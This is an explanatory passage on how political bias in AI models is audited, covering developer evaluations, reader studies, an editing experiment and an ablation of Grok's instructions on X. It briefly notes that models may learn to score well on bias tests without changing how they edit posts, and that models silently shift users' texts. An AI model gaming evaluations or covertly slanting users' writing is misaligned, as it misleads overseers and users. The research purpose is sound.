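The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was small on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. The models were less objective on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

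These faults correspond loosely to the shifts defined earlier. Amplifying the user's slant is much like an extremity shift, and covering one side more than the other could produce a directional shift. But a single score combines the two faults and doesn't show direction, so a model that always favoured the left could get the same score as one that amplified each user's slant.

OpenAI also graded a sample of real traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes and code. If 2% of responses concerned politics, the rate among those could be as high as 0.5%. The estimate also covers only the faults the grader was designed to detect, and an edit that makes a post slightly more favourable to gun control might not count as one.

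Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired prompts, such as one asking for an argument in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and another asking for an argument in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. A model fails a pair if, for instance, it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

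Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Llama's low score depends partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts, its largest disagreement with Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted an answer that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt had asked. Overall, the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise.

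Newer Claude models do better on the same pairs. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. That leaves about 23 uneven pairs instead of 69. The gain came mainly from requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

A score near 100% is good evidence that a model will help both sides, but it doesn't rule out either kind of shift. A model that turned mild arguments for and against a higher minimum wage into equally fierce ones would pass the test while making everyone sound more extreme. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 similarly strengthened most moderate stances on both sides. The score also doesn't show which side the uneven pairs favoured.

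### Slant as readers see it

Other researchers ask people to judge the answers. Harrison (2025), in an article for Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

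The agreement between the two parties matters because a centrist text may look left-wing to someone on the right and right-wing to someone on the left. If only Republicans had seen a left-wing slant, their own position could have explained it. Democrats saw it too, so the text is probably to the left of what most people consider neutral.

Ratings like these measure how readers perceive a text, which matters most for public opinion. But the answers they rated did not express any person's view, so there was no original to compare them with. The writing experiment described earlier avoided this problem by having readers rate both unaided and AI-assisted paragraphs.

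### What the audits leave out

The editing experiment of Tsirtsis and colleagues, which had no users, falls between these audits and a randomised experiment with writers.

| Question | Bias audits above | Editing test without users | Randomised experiment with writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a human draft to depart from? | No | Yes | Yes, if writers provide one |
| Can users reject the output? | No | No | Yes |
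| Do prompts count in proportion to real use? | Rarely | No | Only inside a live product |
| Does the uncertainty allow for shared topics and prompts? | Often unclear | For shared texts and prompt wordings | Yes, with a suitable model |
| Does the result show the shift in published text? | No | Only if users accept the edits | Yes, for the writers and topics studied |

The most important difference is that bias audits don't start from a user's draft. Suppose 80% of the essays a model writes on request about gun control support it. That figure doesn't show whether the model would leave users' own drafts on gun control unchanged or rewrite half of those opposing it.

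Weighting can change the result even if every measurement is right. If a model shifts posts on gun control by 6 points and posts on school uniforms by none, counting the topics equally gives an average of 3 points. But if 90% of posts are about gun control, the average post shifts by 5.4 points. Anthropic counts all its pairs equally and notes that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. IssueBench takes its wording from real users but keeps only one copy of each template, so a very common essay request counts the same as "write a very bad and chaotic rap".

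Clustering by topic matters when someone uses an audit to make a claim about politics in general. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs come from 150 topics, or nine per topic. If topics account for 20% of the variance, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6, and the pairs provide about as much information as 520 independent ones. IssueBench has a million neutral texts per model, but only 212 issues. Neither company's post describes an adjustment for prompts that share a topic, though Anthropic warns that results may vary between runs by more than its confidence intervals indicate.

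This matters less when comparing two models on the same prompts. The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7 if the pairs are independent and 1.1 with a design effect of 2.6. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in either case.

### Whether stated opinions predict edits

If a model's opinions reliably predicted its edits, a simple questionnaire could replace much of the work described in earlier sections. To test this, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement beginning "Regarding [topic], I believe that", and scored it with the classifiers they had used for the edited posts. They then compared this score with the average shift the model introduced when improving people's tweets on the topic.

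The correlation was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in the shifts (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Suppose an auditor flags the half of all combinations of model and topic with the most favourable stated opinions. With a correlation of 0.41, about 63% of the flagged combinations would also be in the top half for shifts towards "in favour", compared with 50% if the auditor had picked them at random. (This assumes that both measures follow a normal distribution.)

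The true correlation could be stronger or weaker than the observed 0.41. Random error in the two measures lowers the observed correlation. If each measure has a reliability of 0.8, the correlation without that error would be 0.41/0.8, or about 0.51. But the comparison covers only five models and six topics, and models from different families gave similar results. If the 30 combinations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation would run from about 0.06 to 0.67. If the models are so similar that there are only six independent points, one per topic, it would run from about −0.60 to 0.92.

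For atheism, a prediction based on a questionnaire would have been in the wrong direction. The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but tended to shift people's tweets against it. One possible reason, suggested earlier, is that the models' warm tone suits religious posts.

IssueBench also matches the editing experiment only in part. All the models it compared with voters wrote against the death penalty more often than for it, and all nine models in the editing experiment moved texts against it. On "the ethics of abortion", GPT-4o-mini's essays were almost always neutral, but all nine models in the editing experiment moved arguments about abortion towards "in favour". The two studies used different models and wordings, so this isn't a clean test, but it is a good reason not to treat neutral essays as proof of neutral editing.

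### How an audit found the cause of a bias on X

Researchers who control every prompt can change one part of the system at a time, which is difficult in an experiment with users. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with "Explain this post", a button on X that prompts the Grok model for background on another user's post. X has published the instructions it gives Grok for this feature, so the researchers could run them on posts of their choice.

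They chose abortion posts from the tweet collection they had used before, keeping only those still available on X and at most one per account. This gave them 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They asked grok-4-1-fast-reasoning to explain each post five times, with web search and X search switched on. Each explanation consists of three single-sentence claims, which makes 1,170 claims in total (78 × 5 × 3). GPT-5.4 labelled each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral, using 15 labelled examples.

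When the post was pro-choice, 35% of the claims supported its stance, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. When the post was pro-life, most of the claims supported its stance and only 4% opposed it. The researchers summarised the difference with two measures:

support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

opposition bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-choice post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-life post)

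The support bias is positive if Grok supports pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The opposition bias is positive if it contradicts pro-choice posts more often than pro-life ones. If Grok treated the two sides alike, both biases would be zero, however often it agreed with posts overall.

A multilevel model accounted for similarity among claims about the same post and among the three claims in each explanation. It estimated a support bias of 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38) and an opposition bias of 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08). The overall tilt for a balanced set of posts is the average of the two, (0.24 + 0.04)/2 = 0.14, so pro-life claims outnumbered pro-choice ones by about 14 in every 100.

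To find the cause, the researchers removed each of four guidelines from X's instructions, one at a time, and repeated the whole procedure. The table shows how adding each guideline to the other three affected the claims.

| Guideline (shortened) | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|
| Include only relevant and surprising context | More neutral claims |
| Avoid stating the obvious | No marked tilt to either side |
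| Be truthful and "based", and challenge mainstream narratives if necessary | Many more pro-life claims, fewer pro-choice and neutral ones |
| Include scientific studies and data | Fewer neutral claims |

Only the guideline about mainstream narratives significantly increased both biases. It added 0.20 to the support bias (0.11 to 0.28) and 0.05 to the opposition bias (0.02 to 0.08). Without it, neither bias was statistically significant. X could therefore remove most of the bias by deleting that one line, without training a new model.

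The remaining support bias is about 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, but this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 78 posts. If its interval is as wide as the one for the full instructions, it runs from about −0.11 to 0.19, so a moderate bias could remain. Removing guidelines one at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. If two guidelines each produced the same bias on their own, removing either would change nothing. Testing all 16 combinations of the four guidelines would detect such cases, but it would take about three times as much testing as the five combinations that the researchers ran.

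The posts cover only one topic, so they don't show whether Grok leans right on other subjects. They also can't show how readers react to the claims. But finding the line responsible didn't require any users. Running the same comparison on readers would have required five randomly assigned groups, each large enough to detect a small change in opinion.

IssueBench, by contrast, can't explain the lean it found. Röttger and colleagues point out that models may favour same-sex marriage because their developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, rather than because of any party's position. They also cite evidence that training models to be truthful tends to move them to the left. Testing these explanations would require varying the training, which commercial developers rarely let outsiders do, whereas instructions are easy to vary once they are public.

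### Using audits and randomised studies together

A developer can run an audit before release, when there are no users to randomise, and repeat it after every update. An audit can also cover hundreds of topics, while the randomised study planned earlier needs more than 500 writers and about 3,000 readers to cover 36. If a model edits 20 drafts on each of 200 topics, there are 4,000 pairs of original and edited texts. Scoring all 8,000 texts with GPT-5.6 would cost about $10 at the prices reported by Li and colleagues, if the texts are short.

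A sensible plan is to use audits for screening and randomised studies for calibration. The audit should start from drafts people have written, because questionnaires predict edits poorly. It should include both sides of every topic and use the product's real instructions. The randomised study then measures how much of the shift remains in the texts that writers accept.

The randomised study should include topics with smaller shifts in the audit as well as those with the largest. Otherwise, researchers would miss topics like atheism, on which the audit may be wrong. They could divide the topics into those with large, medium and small shifts in the audit and draw some at random from each group. If they draw a larger share from one group, they should give each of its topics less weight in the averages.

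They can then use the audit to extend the result to the other topics:

estimated average shift = average shift in the study + b × (audit average for all topics − audit average for the studied topics)

Here b is the slope from a regression of the shift in accepted texts on the shift in the audit. Suppose the audit gives an average leftward shift of 4 points over 200 topics and 5 points over the 36 of them in the randomised study. Accepted texts on those 36 topics shifted left by 3 points, and b is 0.5. The estimated shift in accepted texts over all 200 topics is then 3 + 0.5 × (4 − 5) = 2.5 points.

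The precision this adds depends on how strongly the audit's results correlate with the real shifts. In the earlier example with 36 topics, differences between topics added 0.25 to the variance of the average. An audit with a correlation of 0.41 reduces this by only 17%, to about 0.21. One with a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 0.09, the same as increasing the number of topics from 36 to 100 would. (Both figures assume that the audit covers very many topics.) Nobody has yet measured this correlation for an audit that edits real drafts, so the first calibration study would be valuable just for measuring it.

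After an update, the developer would rerun the audit. If its average rose from 4 points to 7, the expected rise in accepted texts would be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points, which would justify a new randomised study. Repeating the study from time to time is worthwhile even if the audit result doesn't change, because b may change if, for example, users become more careful or the new model's edits are harder to notice.

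Training can also make an audit a less reliable guide to real use. OpenAI built its evaluation to train its models as well as test them, and Anthropic both trains and tests its models for even-handedness. This is reasonable, but a model may learn to do well on that kind of prompt without changing how it edits posts. Keeping some topics and drafts out of training would help detect this.

Anthropic warns that scores for older models differ from those in earlier reports because it updates its evaluations. To compare models over time, a developer should therefore rerun the old model alongside the new one, with the same grader.

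### Whether the law requires either kind of test

Neither EU nor US law clearly requires companies to audit how their AI shifts the stance of users' texts, or to run a randomised study of it. The two main EU laws are the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the Act as not yet in force.

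Under the AI Act, those providers must document how they tested their models and what they found. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce "systemic risks". Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased editing is unlikely to count as one. Stricter rules apply to AI systems intended to influence elections or voting, but a button for improving posts doesn't have that purpose.

The Digital Services Act may be more useful. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce their systemic risks, which include negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that courts would apply the Act to biased edits without proof that the edits affect public debate or voting. A randomised study could supply some of that proof, and access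 to data might help outsiders run one.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act deals with catastrophic risks, not political slant. A July 2025 executive order told U.S. federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but it doesn't require a social network to test the AI that edits its users' posts.
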